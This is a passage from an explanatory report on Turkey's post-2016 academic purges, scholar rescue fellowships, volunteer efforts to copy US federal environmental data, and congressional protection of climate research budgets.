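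The real exchange was probably somewhat better than this, since many of the émigrés were eminent and the Americans who stopped publishing tended to be weaker. Mathematics may also be an unfavorable case. Ganguli found that after Russian scientists moved to the United States, Americans cited their Soviet-era papers more often than similar papers by colleagues who had stayed. Migrants spread ideas in this way more in chemistry and the life sciences than in physics and mathematics. Citations do not prove that the work was useful, but the pattern fits the gains American chemistry made from refugees in the 1930s, when industry could create new jobs.

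### How the programs ended

Soros had always meant ISF to be temporary. When he cut it back after three years, the foundation's main worry was that other donors had not followed with permanent grants, as Gwynne reports in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation*. ISF closed its main programs in 1996. Foreign support as a whole kept growing, from 4.6% of Russian research spending in 1995 to 16.9% in 1999, through joint projects, contracts and the science centers. Vladimir Fortov, a former head of Russia's main grant-making foundation, estimated that the foreign share was far higher in basic research, at about half in 1995.

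Russia's own funding began to recover in 1999, when the government for the first time paid research institutes what it had promised in the budget. The number of researchers rose by 0.8% that year. The donors had preserved a reduced and aging workforce with old equipment. They had also helped make competitive grants and peer review normal in a country that previously had neither. In a 1995 survey, 86% of Russian researchers approved of the new system. But the two Russian foundations that awarded grants this way controlled only about 7% of government spending on civilian research, and the Academy of Sciences kept its institutes and most of its power.

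As Russia grew richer, its government had less reason to accept foreign money. Nationalists and the security agencies had long accused the foundations of spying, and in 2001 the Academy told its institutes to watch their researchers' foreign contacts more closely, though it soon softened the order. By 2007 a senior official of the Russian atomic energy agency had told GAO that the Energy Department's program was no longer relevant, because the economy was strong and Russian scientists no longer posed a risk. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow science center and completed its withdrawal in 2015. The center moved to Kazakhstan, and the Kyiv center stayed open. Russian weapons scientists could not follow the Moscow center, because it had paid them to work in Russia and needed the Russian government's consent to do so.

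## Turkey's academic purges after 2016 and today's scholar rescue programs

In 1933 Turkey hired dozens of the professors Germany had dismissed. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey's government dismissed thousands of academics and barred them from public employment. Many lost their passports along with their posts, so they could not leave the country. Russian scientists in the 1990s, by contrast, had mostly kept their posts and could emigrate, so foreign donors could help them at home or abroad.

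### The petition, the coup and the decrees

The crackdown on academics began before the coup attempt. On January 10, 2016, 1,128 academics published a declaration titled "We will not be party to this crime", calling on the government to end its military campaign in the mostly Kurdish southeast and return to peace talks. The signatories became known as Academics for Peace, and Bianet, a Turkish news site, put their eventual number at 2,212. The government called them traitors. Some universities dismissed them or forced them to retire, and prosecutors began charging them with terrorist propaganda.

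After the attempted coup on July 15, the government declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. It dismissed public employees by decree and printed their names in the official gazette. Verfassungsblog's *Stay Away from Using your Constitutional Rights* (2020), a legal review, reports that the decrees removed more than 130,000 civil servants. They included 406 of the petition's signatories, although the petition predated the coup attempt by six months and was unrelated to it. Amnesty International's *Turkey* (2019) adds that these 406 may never work in public service again.

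Counts of the dismissed academics differ because they cover different dates and kinds of staff. The government had fired 2,346 university employees by early September 2016, according to Physics Today's *Thousands of Turkish academics fired in aftermath of coup attempt* (2016). The National's *Post coup crackdown sees Turkish universities slide in global ratings* later gave a total of more than 5,800 academics. Higher figures, such as 8,535, include administrators. Hosoglu and Aktürk's *The Aftereffects of Mass Dismissals and Detentions of Academics at Turkish Universities* (2024) has the most useful count, which is based on the decrees themselves. It found that the government dismissed 3,452 full, associate and assistant professors, or 5.7% of the 60,385 at state universities. The government also closed 15 private universities, putting all their academics out of work.

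A small minority of those dismissed had signed the petition. Academics protested at the time that the people being fired had merely signed it and did not belong to the Gülen movement, the religious network that the government blamed for the coup, but this was true of only some of them.

### Canceled passports

The government also canceled signatories' passports, according to İHD, Turkey's Human Rights Association. Without a passport, a scholar cannot get a visa to take up a post at a foreign university. The committees of the 1930s could do so much for German scholars partly because most of those scholars were free to leave.

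Under the rules of Germany's Philipp Schwartz Initiative, a government can generally block a scholar's fellowship by withholding their passport for a year. The initiative pays German universities to host threatened researchers, and is named after the pathologist who found posts in Istanbul for his dismissed German colleagues. The Humboldt Foundation's *Philipp Schwartz-Initiative für gefährdete Forschende Verwendungsbestimmungen* (2025) requires fellows to do their research in Germany, and the stipend begins only when they arrive. If a scholar's government delays the departure, the university can postpone the start, but generally by no more than 12 months. The foundation has good reason for a limit, since money reserved for someone who can't travel can't be used to support someone else.

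Losing a passport can also hurt scholars who are already abroad, because they may need it to travel or renew a residence permit. In September 2026 Zambia revoked the passport of Sishuwa Sishuwa, a scholar of African politics at Stellenbosch University in South Africa. Scholars at Risk's *SAR calls on Zambian authorities to immediately reinstate Dr. Sishuwa’s passport* (2026) describes the revocation as retaliation against a critic.

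Scholars who could not leave Turkey had to find ways of working there. In Kocaeli, Ankara, Izmir and other cities, dismissed signatories set up "solidarity academies" to give lectures and seminars outside the university system. Exiled academics in Germany founded Off-University in 2017 so that purged scholars could teach online, whether or not they had left Turkey. Both arrangements kept people teaching and in touch with their fields without a visa or a public employer's consent. But they suited sociologists better than chemists, who need a laboratory, and the academies could not award Turkish degrees.

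### The Constitutional Court and the appeals commission

The signatories had more success against the criminal charges than against the dismissals. By the summer of 2019, courts had convicted 204 of the 822 signatories on trial and sentenced them to between 15 and 36 months in prison, but suspended most of the sentences. Only the political scientist Füsun Üstel began serving a sentence, and she spent two and a half months in prison.

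On July 26, 2019, the Constitutional Court ruled that the convictions violated freedom of expression. The judges split eight to eight, and the court's president had the deciding vote. A lower court acquitted a signatory for the first time on September 6. The National Academies' *Hundreds of Turkish Academics Acquitted following Constitutional Court Decision* (2019) reports that many others had won acquittals by early November.

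The ruling did not give the dismissed academics their jobs back. The court had declined to hear their cases and referred them to a commission that the government had set up to review the emergency measures. This commission had no authority to consider whether a dismissal violated freedom of expression. By July 2020 it had decided 108,200 (86%) of the 126,300 applications it had received from all kinds of public employees, and Verfassungsblog found that none of the decisions concerned a signatory. With so many applications decided, the commission is very unlikely to have missed every signatory by chance.

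A refusal would have helped the signatories more than no decision. Bianet explains that academics rejected by the commission could appeal to the Council of State, Turkey's highest administrative court, which had to follow the Constitutional Court's ruling. Until the commission decided, they had nothing to appeal. Four years after the first decrees, the commission had not reinstated any signatories.

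### What happened to Turkish research

Early reports overstated the damage. Chemistry World's *Turkish crackdown takes toll on academic output* (2017) reported that Turkish academics were publishing 28% fewer papers than before the coup attempt, but that analysis covered only 12 selected universities. Hosoglu and Aktürk used Web of Science, a large journal index, to count papers from all 108 state universities and found an 8.1% fall between 2016 and 2017.

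Output had been growing quickly until then, so they also estimated how much the universities would have published without the purge. They drew a straight line through the totals for 2012 to 2016 and extended it by three years. For 2017 this gives

shortfall = (expected − observed) ÷ expected = (55,643 − 47,940) ÷ 55,643 = 13.8%

The shortfall was 13.4% in 2018 and 12.0% in 2019, and totaled about 23,500 papers over the three years. Hosoglu and Aktürk point out that this is far more than one would expect from losing 5.7% of professors, and conclude that the academics who stayed also published less.

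The estimate assumes that the earlier growth would have continued. The number of professors at these universities had risen by 39% in the four years before the purge, as Turkey opened and enlarged universities, and growth that fast might have slowed anyway. The estimate also lacks a comparison country. A better test compares universities that lost many professors with those that lost few, since all of them went through the same coup, emergency and economy. The percentages below are calculated from the study's averages for each group.

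| Share of a university's professors dismissed | Average papers, 2016 | 2017 | 2019 | Change, 2016–2017 | Change, 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 606 | 570 | 670 | −6% | +10% |
| 5% to 10% | 413 | 374 | 451 | −10% | +9% |
| 10% or more | 336 | 291 | 354 | −14% | +5% |

The more professors a university lost, the more its output fell in 2017 and the less it had grown by 2019. This is reasonable evidence that the dismissals themselves did harm. However, the gap between the hardest-hit and least affected universities was modest, at about five percentage points by 2019. Output at the hardest-hit universities had also dropped by 7% in 2016, when most of the papers published must have predated the coup attempt, so some of their difficulties may have started earlier.

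Even the least affected universities published 6% less in 2017. Fear, detentions and travel restrictions could explain this by reducing the output of academics who kept their jobs. If so, Turkey differs from Nazi Germany, where Waldinger found that established scientists who stayed went on publishing about as much as before. An earlier study by Aktürk found a decline among the family medicine academics who remained in Turkey. But the 5.7% figure leaves out the lecturers and research assistants who lost their posts, many of whom also wrote papers. The universities therefore lost a larger share of their research staff than that figure suggests, and the decline among the remaining professors may be smaller than it appears.

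The government soon filled the gaps, at least in numbers. State universities had 67,382 professors in 2019, 12% more than in 2016, but published slightly fewer papers per professor. Akturk and Gumustekin found a similar pattern in physiology, where they could follow individuals. Of 240 physiology professors in post on the day of the coup attempt, 31 lost their jobs, and universities had hired 31 new ones by December 2020. The average number of publications grew by 29.6% from 2009–2012 to 2013–2016, but by only 5.1% over the next four years. New appointees may need time to catch up, and four years is too short to tell whether they are weaker than the people they replaced.

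Hosoglu and Aktürk, who both work in Germany, write that critical research on this subject is not currently feasible in Turkey. The purge has therefore made its own effects harder to study.

### How the rescue programs work

Some of today's programs descend directly from those of the 1930s. The British council that Beveridge helped found is now the Council for At-Risk Academics, or Cara. It runs fellowships that bring academics to safety and regional programs for those who stay closer to home. It dropped the word "refugee" from its name in 2014 because many of the people it helps do not see themselves as refugees and hope to go back.

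The Institute of International Education (IIE) in New York, which had organized the American committee for displaced scholars in 1933, started a permanent Scholar Rescue Fund in 2002. According to *A Beacon of Hope* (Witherell, 2020), a history published by the institute, its leaders had concluded that people died while rescuers organized from scratch for each crisis. They wanted to hedge against future crises by having an endowment and a list of willing universities ready in advance.

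By June 2020 the fund had helped 868 scholars from 60 countries and approved more than $33 million in grants, or about $38,000 per scholar. It often places scholars near home, which can make it easier for them to return. Between 2007 and 2014 it supported nearly 300 Iraqis, more than 100 of them at universities in Jordan, and arranged distance teaching so they could keep working with students in Iraq. Marycelin Baba, a Nigerian virologist, held fellowships in South Africa and Kenya after Islamist insurgents overran her hometown in 2012, and went back in 2017 to run a polio laboratory. The fund naturally chose its best cases for its own history, so hers shows only that return is possible.

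Scholars at Risk is mainly a broker between scholars and its member universities, which host them in roles ranging from professor to student, according to its *Host a scholar* (2016). Scholars at Risk also checks whether applicants to other programs are in danger. France's PAUSE program, which began in 2017, pays part of the cost of hosting a researcher, and the host institution pays the rest.

The Philipp Schwartz Initiative is more generous than most. The Humboldt Foundation's *Free science* (2025) says that other programs usually run for only a few months, whereas its own fellows can stay for up to three years. The foundation pays €3,000 a month for 24 months. In the third year it pays for up to six more months if the university finds money for the same number. The university also gets €20,000 for each fellow, to spend on things like administrative help and conference travel. With a monthly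 travel allowance of €100, the first two years come to:

24 × (€3,000 + €100) + €20,000 = €94,400

Full health insurance and the partner allowance raise this to almost €110,000. That is more than double the Scholar Rescue Fund's average, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The fund's average covers 18 years and many cheaper countries, and it excludes any contributions from hosts.

The Humboldt Foundation's *Philipp Schwartz Initiative for researchers at risk* requires a German institution to nominate candidates, who cannot apply themselves. Candidates need a doctorate, evidence that they are in danger, suitable language skills and some prospect of finding work afterward. They must not have lived outside their own country for more than five years. The number of applications per place would therefore be a poor measure of demand, because it leaves out anyone who fails to find a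 German institution to nominate them.

By December 2025 the Philipp Schwartz Initiative had supported 674 researchers at 147 institutions, according to the Humboldt Foundation's *Dossier Academic Freedom and Philipp Schwartz Initiative*. Turks were the largest group, at 31.6%, or about 213 people. Even if all of them had been dismissed from Turkish universities, they would make up less than 4% of the academics who were dismissed. The total share who escaped was higher, because some left through other programs or found jobs abroad themselves. In the 1930s, about half of the scholars dismissed in Germany had found posts abroad within four years.

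### After the grant

In 2019 the Viennese consultancy Technopolis evaluated the initiative for the Humboldt Foundation, surveying fellows from the first four selection rounds, their mentors and the project managers. The foundation's *Evaluation of the Philipp Schwartz Initiative* reports that the program had largely achieved its four goals: to build support structures at universities, host researchers temporarily, make German academia aware of the problem, and establish the foundation as an important organization in the field. Getting fellows into permanent jobs was not one of the goals. The fourth round was in August 2018, so many of the fellows were still on their first grant.

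The survey is more informative about why fellows found it hard to move on. Almost three-quarters of those who answered lacked advanced German when they arrived, and three-quarters had brought at least one child. Of the 52 Turks who answered, 41 said they still felt Turkey's political tensions in Germany. Many fellows also disliked being on stipends while their colleagues had employment contracts. With a stipend, they had to arrange their own insurance and felt less a part of the institution. The evaluators recommended contracts instead, and the foundation later offered them, but by December 2025 it had suspended that option until further notice.

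According to the foundation's most recent figure, 55% of former fellows have found a job or further funding. This includes people who left Germany or left research, and others who moved to another temporary grant, so the share retained in lasting research posts in Germany must be lower. The foundation also chooses fellows partly for their job prospects, as the Rockefeller Foundation did, so some would probably have found work without a fellowship. At €94,400 per fellowship, the program spends about €172,000 for every fellow who goes on to a job or another grant.

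The percentage of rescued scholars who remain in research also depends on when they are surveyed. Jeff Wilkesmann, a Venezuelan biochemist, came to Mannheim in 2017. When his fellowship ended in 2019, he sent out many applications and eventually moved into science management, so a survey taken then would have counted him as lost to research. In 2024 he became a permanent professor at a technical university in Bavaria. Rana Alsalim, a Syrian cancer researcher who also arrived in 2017, moved from a university research group to industry and was still looking for a permanent position by 2025. Two or three years may be long enough to restart a career, but that is often too little time to make it secure, as the rescuers of the 1930s also found.

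### Money and demand

The Scholar Rescue Fund received a record number of applications in each of 2017, 2018 and 2019, and supported nearly 200 people in 2019. By early 2026 there was also too little capacity to check which scholars were in danger. The Humboldt Foundation warned universities that two outside charities, Scholars at Risk and Cara, could process only a limited number of threat assessments for the next round of its program because of the many crises elsewhere. Candidates from Afghanistan, Sudan and Ukraine could submit a signed statement instead, but most others needed an assessment by a credible outside body or proof of protection through an EU asylum procedure.

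That round offered up to 37 fellowships worldwide. At the rates above, 37 fellowships cost between €3.5 million and €4.1 million, a small sum for a government. Most of the money comes from the German Foreign Office. The initiative began with temporary funding, and the German parliament and the Foreign Office made it permanent in September 2018. Private donors also contribute, including the American Mellon Foundation, which had given $3 million by 2025. The rules now list four of the earlier German donors only as past supporters.

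The initiative's permanent funding is still not guaranteed, because the rules make every payment subject to money being available in the budget. It therefore depends heavily on one German ministry. The initiative could probably survive the loss of any other single donor, but it probably would not survive if the German government lost interest.

The United States used to be among the leaders in rescuing scholars. Robert Quinn, executive director of Scholars at Risk, based at New York University, told the Humboldt Foundation in 2025 that Europe was now doing much more. He also described travel bans and growing political interference in the United States. So far this had produced little demand for rescue in Germany. The foundation's president, Robert Schlögl, said that the Philipp Schwartz Initiative had received one inquiry from the United States.

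## Copying US environmental data after the 2016 election

In late 2016, American researchers who expected political interference tried to protect data, the part of research capacity that is easiest to copy. Donald Trump had just been elected president after calling human-caused climate change a hoax and vowing to dismantle most of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Graduate fellows at the University of Pennsylvania feared that his administration would take federal climate data offline. Their program's director, Bethany Wiggin, and two university librarians started DataRefuge to copy the data first. One of the librarians, Janz (2019), recalls in *The Data Refuge Project for Protecting Federal Data in the United States* that the George W. Bush administration and Stephen Harper's government in Canada had recently restricted access to research.

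American law did little to protect federal web pages from removal. The government had long sent its printed publications to libraries around the country, so no agency could easily withdraw every copy, but federal websites had no such backup. Nost, Gehrke and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020* that taking down a web page does not count as destroying a record under the Federal Records Act. Britain has required everything on the UK web to be deposited in the British Library since 2013.

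DataRefuge worked with the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network of researchers that formed in November 2016. Both also contributed material to the End of Term web archive. Its partners, which include the Library of Congress and the nonprofit Internet Archive, had copied government websites at the end of each presidential term since 2008.

### How the volunteers made copies

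DataRefuge and the Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed researchers about which datasets they valued most and where else the data were stored. Wiggin (2017) explains in *How Data Refuge works* that data stored in only one place are the most vulnerable. EDGI instead went through agencies office by office and listed the pages that covered each office's work, which let people without scientific training help.

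At public events called data rescues, volunteers first looked for web pages that a crawler could copy. A crawler is a program that saves a page, then follows its links and saves those pages too. Volunteers used a browser extension to send the addresses of these pages to the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine lets anyone view old versions of a page.

Crawlers usually cannot fill in a search form, so they miss data that a website shows only in response to a query. According to EDGI's *Archiving Data*, volunteers nominated 63,076 pages, of which 21,798 contained datasets or other material that might need separate treatment. These included 7,129 pages with interactive features, 6,792 with many files, and 3,576 with a database.

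Programmers wrote scripts to download all the files on a page, or to query a database repeatedly until they had its contents. DataRefuge's guide for these programmers, *What Do Harvesters Do?*, suggests typing an asterisk into the search box in case it returns everything, or asking somebody with better access for a full copy. The programmers also had to look for any explanation of the data, because a spreadsheet of unlabeled numbers may be useless to a scientist.

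Wiggin worried that a faulty or falsified copy could spread after the original was gone, when nobody could compare the two. Each package therefore contained the unmodified data, a snapshot of the web page, the extraction scripts, and a record of the address, date, method and person responsible. An expert compared the data with the government's version, and preservation specialists then calculated checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's entire contents, so if it still matches the one from 2017, the file has almost certainly not changed since then. But a matching checksum cannot show that the copy was accurate in 2017. For that, users have to trust the people who checked it, so DataRefuge recorded who had handled the data at every step.

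Volunteers uploaded the packages to cloud storage and listed them in a public catalog, as Project ARCC's *DataRescue Philly* (2017) describes. DataRefuge planned to mirror its collection in several places so that it would not depend on one institution. The crawled pages went to the Internet Archive, one of several End of Term partners that saved government websites.

### How much they copied and how little disappeared

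The volunteers held about 50 events, most between January and May 2017, and collected just over 400 datasets from 33 agencies, or about eight per event. The events drew thousands of people in total, according to C&RL News, a magazine for academic librarians. Many of them were nominating pages or doing other work, but extracting data by hand was clearly slow. Automated crawling covered far more, with the Internet Archive saving over 200 terabytes of government material between fall 2016 and spring 2017, about half from websites and half from federal file servers.

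Very little of the original data disappeared. Of the roughly 100 datasets that student workers had unpacked so far, only a few were duplicates, too messy to use, or no longer at their original address, according to an update from Janz quoted in *Data Refuge Project Shares Statistics, Update in New Blog Post* (Price, 2018). DataRefuge did not know whether anybody was using its copies. Most of the material reported missing had moved to a government archive or survived at the Internet Archive, but agencies had also removed a few things that no rescue group was known to have copied. EDGI's report *Changing the Digital Climate* likewise found no evidence that the government had removed climate data in Trump's first year.

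Government websites changed much more than the data did. Nost and colleagues, who belong to EDGI, compared 8,813 pages that the Wayback Machine had saved in the first half of both 2016 and 2020. Use of the term "climate change" on these pages fell by 38%, partly because agencies had removed whole pages. The researchers also mapped the links among 2,478 EPA pages. By 2020, about a fifth of these pages had no links from any other page in the sample. The EPA's climate change site was one of the agency's 35 most linked-to pages in 2016. The agency took it down in April 2017, and by summer 2020 only six pages in the sample still linked to its address.

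These figures cover only pages that EDGI chose to monitor because it considered them important, so the figures may not hold for federal websites in general. Some removals had innocent explanations. The National Park Service took down climate plans for 92 parks in 2017 and restored them after updating them to meet accessibility rules. But other removals could affect policy directly. The EPA replaced its site on the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era climate regulation, before the public could comment on the plan's repeal.

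An agency can make data less useful without deleting them, either by removing the links and explanations people need to find and understand them or by no longer collecting new data. A copy protects against deletion, and against loss of visibility if people know where to find it, but it cannot supply measurements that nobody has made. During Trump's first term, the EPA left its climate indicators online but never updated them. In 2021, the EPA's version and any copy made in January 2017 were both four years out of date. Preventing this loss requires a substitute that can continue the assessments and observations.

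From the start, Janz's group considered budget cuts a more pressing threat than censorship, because government employees maintained nearly all federal data on government computers. With less money, the agencies could lose both those employees and the studies that produced new data.

### The removals of 2025 and 2026

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the removals were faster and included many datasets. About 8,000 web pages and 3,000 datasets went offline in the last week of January, according to WashU Libraries, though at least some came back later. Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025) reports that EDGI recorded 632 important changes to environmental websites in the first 100 days, compared with 371 in the same period of 2017.

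*Climate of Suppression* (Pacenza, Gehrke et al., 2025) describes how EDGI finds these changes. EDGI or the Internet Archive saves 4,429 pages every other weekday, software compares the versions, and people decide which differences matter. EDGI found 70% more changes than in 2017 while watching only about a fifth as many pages. But it had chosen those pages partly based on what had changed in the first term, so they were probably more likely to change. The 70% increase is therefore only a rough guide to how much faster the government was changing its websites.

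| Resource | What the government did in 2025 | What exists outside government |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tools for identifying disadvantaged communities | Removed all nine by mid-February | Working copies of several tools, or their data |
| Website of the National Climate Assessments | Removed it around July 1 | A copy from November 2024 |
| Climate.gov, a public information site | Redirected the homepage and dismissed the staff who produced its content | A successor by former staff |
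| Database of disasters costing at least $1 billion | Stopped updating it but left the old data online | A continuation by a nonprofit |

The groups preserving the data were better prepared in 2025 than in 2017. EDGI and others had formed a coalition in 2024, Public Environmental Data Partners, to preserve federal environmental data and tools. Within two days of the 2025 inauguration, the government removed one of the main screening tools, which had guided federal spending toward disadvantaged communities. The coalition put a working copy online. The copy of the climate assessments was also a hedge, made more than seven months before the shock.

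A working tool costs more to preserve than a dataset. Somebody has to maintain the software and pay for a server for as long as people need it. A screening tool also depends on statistics about pollution and income, so even an exact copy will become outdated if agencies stop publishing new figures.

Former climate.gov staff built a successor site, climate.us, and the nonprofit Climate Central took over the disaster database and hired the scientist who had run it. Both are substitutes rather than copies, because they continue the work. The disaster database was well suited to this because it mostly compiles losses that others have already recorded. A charity would find it far harder to replace a national network of instruments.

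Lawsuits put some material back on official websites, where people already looked for it. The Department of Agriculture deleted many climate pages, reports and tools in January 2025. Farmers and environmental groups sued in February, and the department began restoring the material in May. After a court order in another case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention restored its index of environmental and health burdens, but added a banner disowning the contents.

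The removals continued in 2026. By July the Energy Department had taken down more than 1,600 webpages, according to Yoder's *Energy Department removes more than 1,600 webpages from public website* (2026). The EPA took down its climate research homepage in September (EDGI, *EPA's Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark*, 2026). By November the administration had terminated or altered hundreds of datasets, according to a Guardian investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Quietly Scrubs Government Data* (2026). That total counts terminated and altered datasets together, so it does not show how much copying could have saved.

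Some of the lost research had not yet been done. The administration halted work on the next National Climate Assessment, due in 2028, and dismissed its authors. Mulkey (2026) reports in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that the agency's estimates, which communities had used for decades to hold polluters accountable, were missing in 2026. Volunteers could save earlier years' estimates but had no new ones to copy.

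### Whether the 2017 effort was worthwhile

Johnson and Kubas were skeptical of DataRefuge in their library journal article *Spotlight on Digital Government Information Preservation*. Much of what it had copied was still on government websites, and its documentation was generally too thin for anyone to use the data years later. They blamed this partly on the decision to put authenticity ahead of usability. Programmers had to leave the data exactly as they found them, even if they were messy, so that later users could check for changes. Johnson and Kubas added that the movement had stalled without a plan for continuing.

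The organizers accepted some of this. Janz wrote that the government had no good inventory of its data, so the volunteers could not tell what share they had copied or what to copy next. She also thought enthusiasm for the events could not last. DataRefuge and EDGI stopped supporting the original workflow in May 2017, and the events ended in June.

Wiggin had called the project an "insurance policy", according to SPARC's *Penn Data Refuge Project*, and copying data can be worthwhile even if the originals are never lost. But by 2025 the copies no longer gave much protection. Those from spring 2017 were missing almost eight years of new data, and some of the tools that the government removed in 2025 had not existed when the volunteers were at work.

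The skills and contacts lasted better than the copies. EDGI began working with the Internet Archive through the 2017 events and credits this partnership with making its later monitoring possible. It still had the staff, software and partners to start tracking changes on the day Trump returned to office. The International Society for Biocuration included the 2017 instructions in a list of resources for later rescuers. A new volunteer group, the Data Rescue Project, formed in early 2025. In its first year it saved more than 2,500 datasets from over 90 agencies with the help of more than 900 volunteers, according to its report *A Year in Data Rescue*. That was about six times as many as DataRefuge had collected, though databases were still difficult to copy.

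It is hard to say how much of this depended on the earlier effort. The End of Term partners had collected over 500 terabytes when their 2024–2025 crawl was two-thirds complete, according to the *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive*. But they had run such crawls since 2008 and would presumably have run this one without the 2016 effort. The new volunteers might also have organized without an example to follow. EDGI is the strongest case for a lasting benefit, since it grew out of the 2016 alarm and never stopped working.

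Some of the old copies may also yet become useful. Most of the missing material had only moved to government archives, which seemed reassuring in 2018. In October 2026, Santarsiero (2026), in *The EPA is quietly killing its web archive*, reported that the EPA's archive was scheduled to disappear. It held tens of thousands of documents, including material on the climate pages removed in Trump's first term. A copy from 2017 may soon be the only version of some of these documents that the public can read.

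## Substitutes for US federal climate work, 2017–2021

Besides copies of old data, American climate research needed money for new measurements. Whether the research continued after 2016 depended mainly on the federal budget, and the first Trump administration proposed deep cuts in all four of its budget requests. States, universities and charities set up substitutes for some of the work they expected the government to drop. But Congress rejected most of the cuts, which preserved far more research than the substitutes did.

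### What the White House asked for and what Congress provided

The US president proposes a budget, but Congress decides what each agency gets. The amounts proposed and approved differed widely every year for the EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service and much of the country's climate monitoring. The gap was widest for ARPA-E, a small Energy Department agency that funds new energy technology and that the White House wanted to close.

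| Fiscal year | EPA, requested / provided ($ billion) | NOAA, requested / provided ($ billion) | ARPA-E, requested / provided ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.7 / 8.9 | 4.8 / 5.8 | 20 / 353 |
| 2019 | 6.1 / 8.8 | 4.6 / 5.4 | 0 / 366 |
| 2020 | 6.2 / 9.1 | 4.5 / 5.4 | 0 / 425 |
| 2021 | 6.7 / 9.2 | 4.6 / 5.4 | 0 / 427 |

Most of the earlier figures come from Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union (AGU). The EPA's 2018 total includes emergency money and comes from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) FY2018 Appropriations*. *Final FY19 Appropriations* (Behrens, 2019) attributes NOAA's drop in 2019 to planned reductions in spending on satellites and aircraft, so it was not a political cut.

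Agency totals are a crude measure of research funding, since much of the EPA's money goes to other uses, such as grants for water systems. Four accounts that fund environmental and climate research are a more useful measure: the EPA's science and technology account, NOAA's research office, NASA's Earth science division, and the Energy Department's biological and environmental research. For 2020 and 2021 combined, the administration requested $6.2 billion for these accounts, and Congress provided $8.1 billion. The requests and outcomes appear in Bergstrom's *FY2020 Spending Deal Passes with Average Marks for Science* (2019), AGU's *President's budget request is a disappointment for science* (2020), and Bergstrom's *Science stands steady in Fiscal Year 2021 spending* (2020).

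The difference is nearly $1 billion a year. That probably overstates how much funding Congress protected, because a White House that expects Congress to refuse can ask for deeper cuts than it wants.

Congress also protected particular projects by name. The administration wanted to cancel five NASA Earth science missions, and the 2018 spending act funded four of them; NASA had already canceled the fifth. The same year, Congress gave the EPA no money for a "workforce reshaping" plan and told it not to expect to close regional offices. The 2020 act set aside $3 million at NOAA for the National Climate Assessment, the government's main report on how climate change affects the country.

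Yogin Kothari of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, credited these results to lobbying by scientists and to lawmakers' knowledge of what the programs did for their constituents. But Congress also had more money to spend. *Science Receives Windfall in Final 2018 Spending Bill* (Thomas, Henry and colleagues, 2018) reports that a deal on spending limits had just given Congress room to add $60 billion, or 12%, to nondefense programs. Congress might have given climate research less if the money had had to come from other programs.

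Even with this money, climate research did worse than other science. In 2018 the budget of the National Institutes of Health rose 9% and that of the Energy Department's Office of Science rose 16%. Funding for NASA's Earth science, NOAA's climate research and the EPA's science account stayed about flat, a small cut after inflation. Issues in Science and Technology's *From the Hill* (2019) put the EPA's 2019 research budget at about 36% below its 2005 level after inflation. Most of that decline therefore came before Trump took office.

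The protection also came close to failing at least once. For 2019 the administration proposed cutting NOAA's climate research by 38%, or about $60 million, and the House of Representatives agreed. The program kept its funding because the final act followed the Senate's version.

### Departures and self-censorship

Congress can fund a job much more easily than it can make an agency fill it or a scientist stay in it. A Senate committee complained in its report on the fiscal 2019 budget that the National Weather Service still had long-standing vacancies after several years of more than adequate funding. Congress does not set staffing levels at the EPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2021 Appropriations* (2020).

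The Washington Post found in 2018 that nearly 1,600 people had left the EPA in the Trump administration's first 18 months, at least 260 of them scientists, while the agency had hired fewer than 400. Some federal researchers retired early and others moved to universities or abroad, a few on grants from France. In 2018 Congress also took back $7 million from the EPA's science account because the agency had fewer employees to pay.

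Some scientists who stayed avoided the subject of climate change. In early 2018, the Union of Concerned Scientists sent a survey to more than 63,000 federal scientists, and only about 7% answered. Roughly a fifth of those who answered said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, without anyone ordering them to. Unhappy scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be much lower. The survey still shows that some scientists censored themselves, which can't be seen in budget tables.

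### Independent panels

The climate advisory committee that moved to Columbia University was a substitute for advice about the National Climate Assessment, not for the assessment itself. The committee had been meeting since 2016 to work out how states, towns and companies could make better use of the assessments. A 1990 law requires the government to report on climate change every four years, and the administration published the fourth assessment in 2017 and 2018.

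The administration dissolved the committee in August 2017. According to Columbia Climate School's *Climate Advisory Panel Disbanded by Trump Is Revived* (2018), New York State and the university's Earth Institute revived it the following January. Pace Law Library reports that the American Meteorological Society and New York's energy research authority also contributed money. Most of the former members took part, along with state, local and tribal officials. In April 2019, the revived group published a report on the support communities needed to act on climate science.

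New York's governor said the committee could now work "without political interference", according to Eos. The committee had also lost direct access to the federal officials who would plan the next assessment. It lost no legal power, because the original committee, too, could only make recommendations.

A panel on air pollution was in a similar position, but its advice concerned a legally binding limit. In October 2018 the EPA dismissed about 20 experts who were helping it review its standard for fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs. A year later, 20 former members met near Washington, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, and followed the agency's usual procedure as closely as they could. They concluded that the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic meter did not protect public health and recommended lowering it to between 8 and 10.

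The EPA kept the limit at 12 in December 2020, then lowered it to 9 in February 2024, under President Biden. The independent panel was at most partly responsible for the change, because official advisers had reviewed the evidence again by then. But its members had prepared a detailed scientific case that a willing government could use. They could do this because reviewing published studies takes expertise and time but no laboratory. An independent group could not have run the monitoring stations that supplied much of the evidence.

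### States and a satellite

The US Climate Alliance was a substitute for federal climate policy more than for research. The governors of New York, California and Washington founded it in June 2017, when Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. By 2020, about half the states had joined. Scientific American's *States to Revive Climate Panel Disbanded by Trump* describes the revival of the assessment committee as part of the same effort.

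The alliance could not compel states to act, but members had their own laws, such as California's 2018 requirement for carbon-free electricity by 2045 and New York's 2019 climate act. These laws bound companies and state agencies and gave the states a reason to pay for climate information. They did not replace the federal research that produced most of that information.

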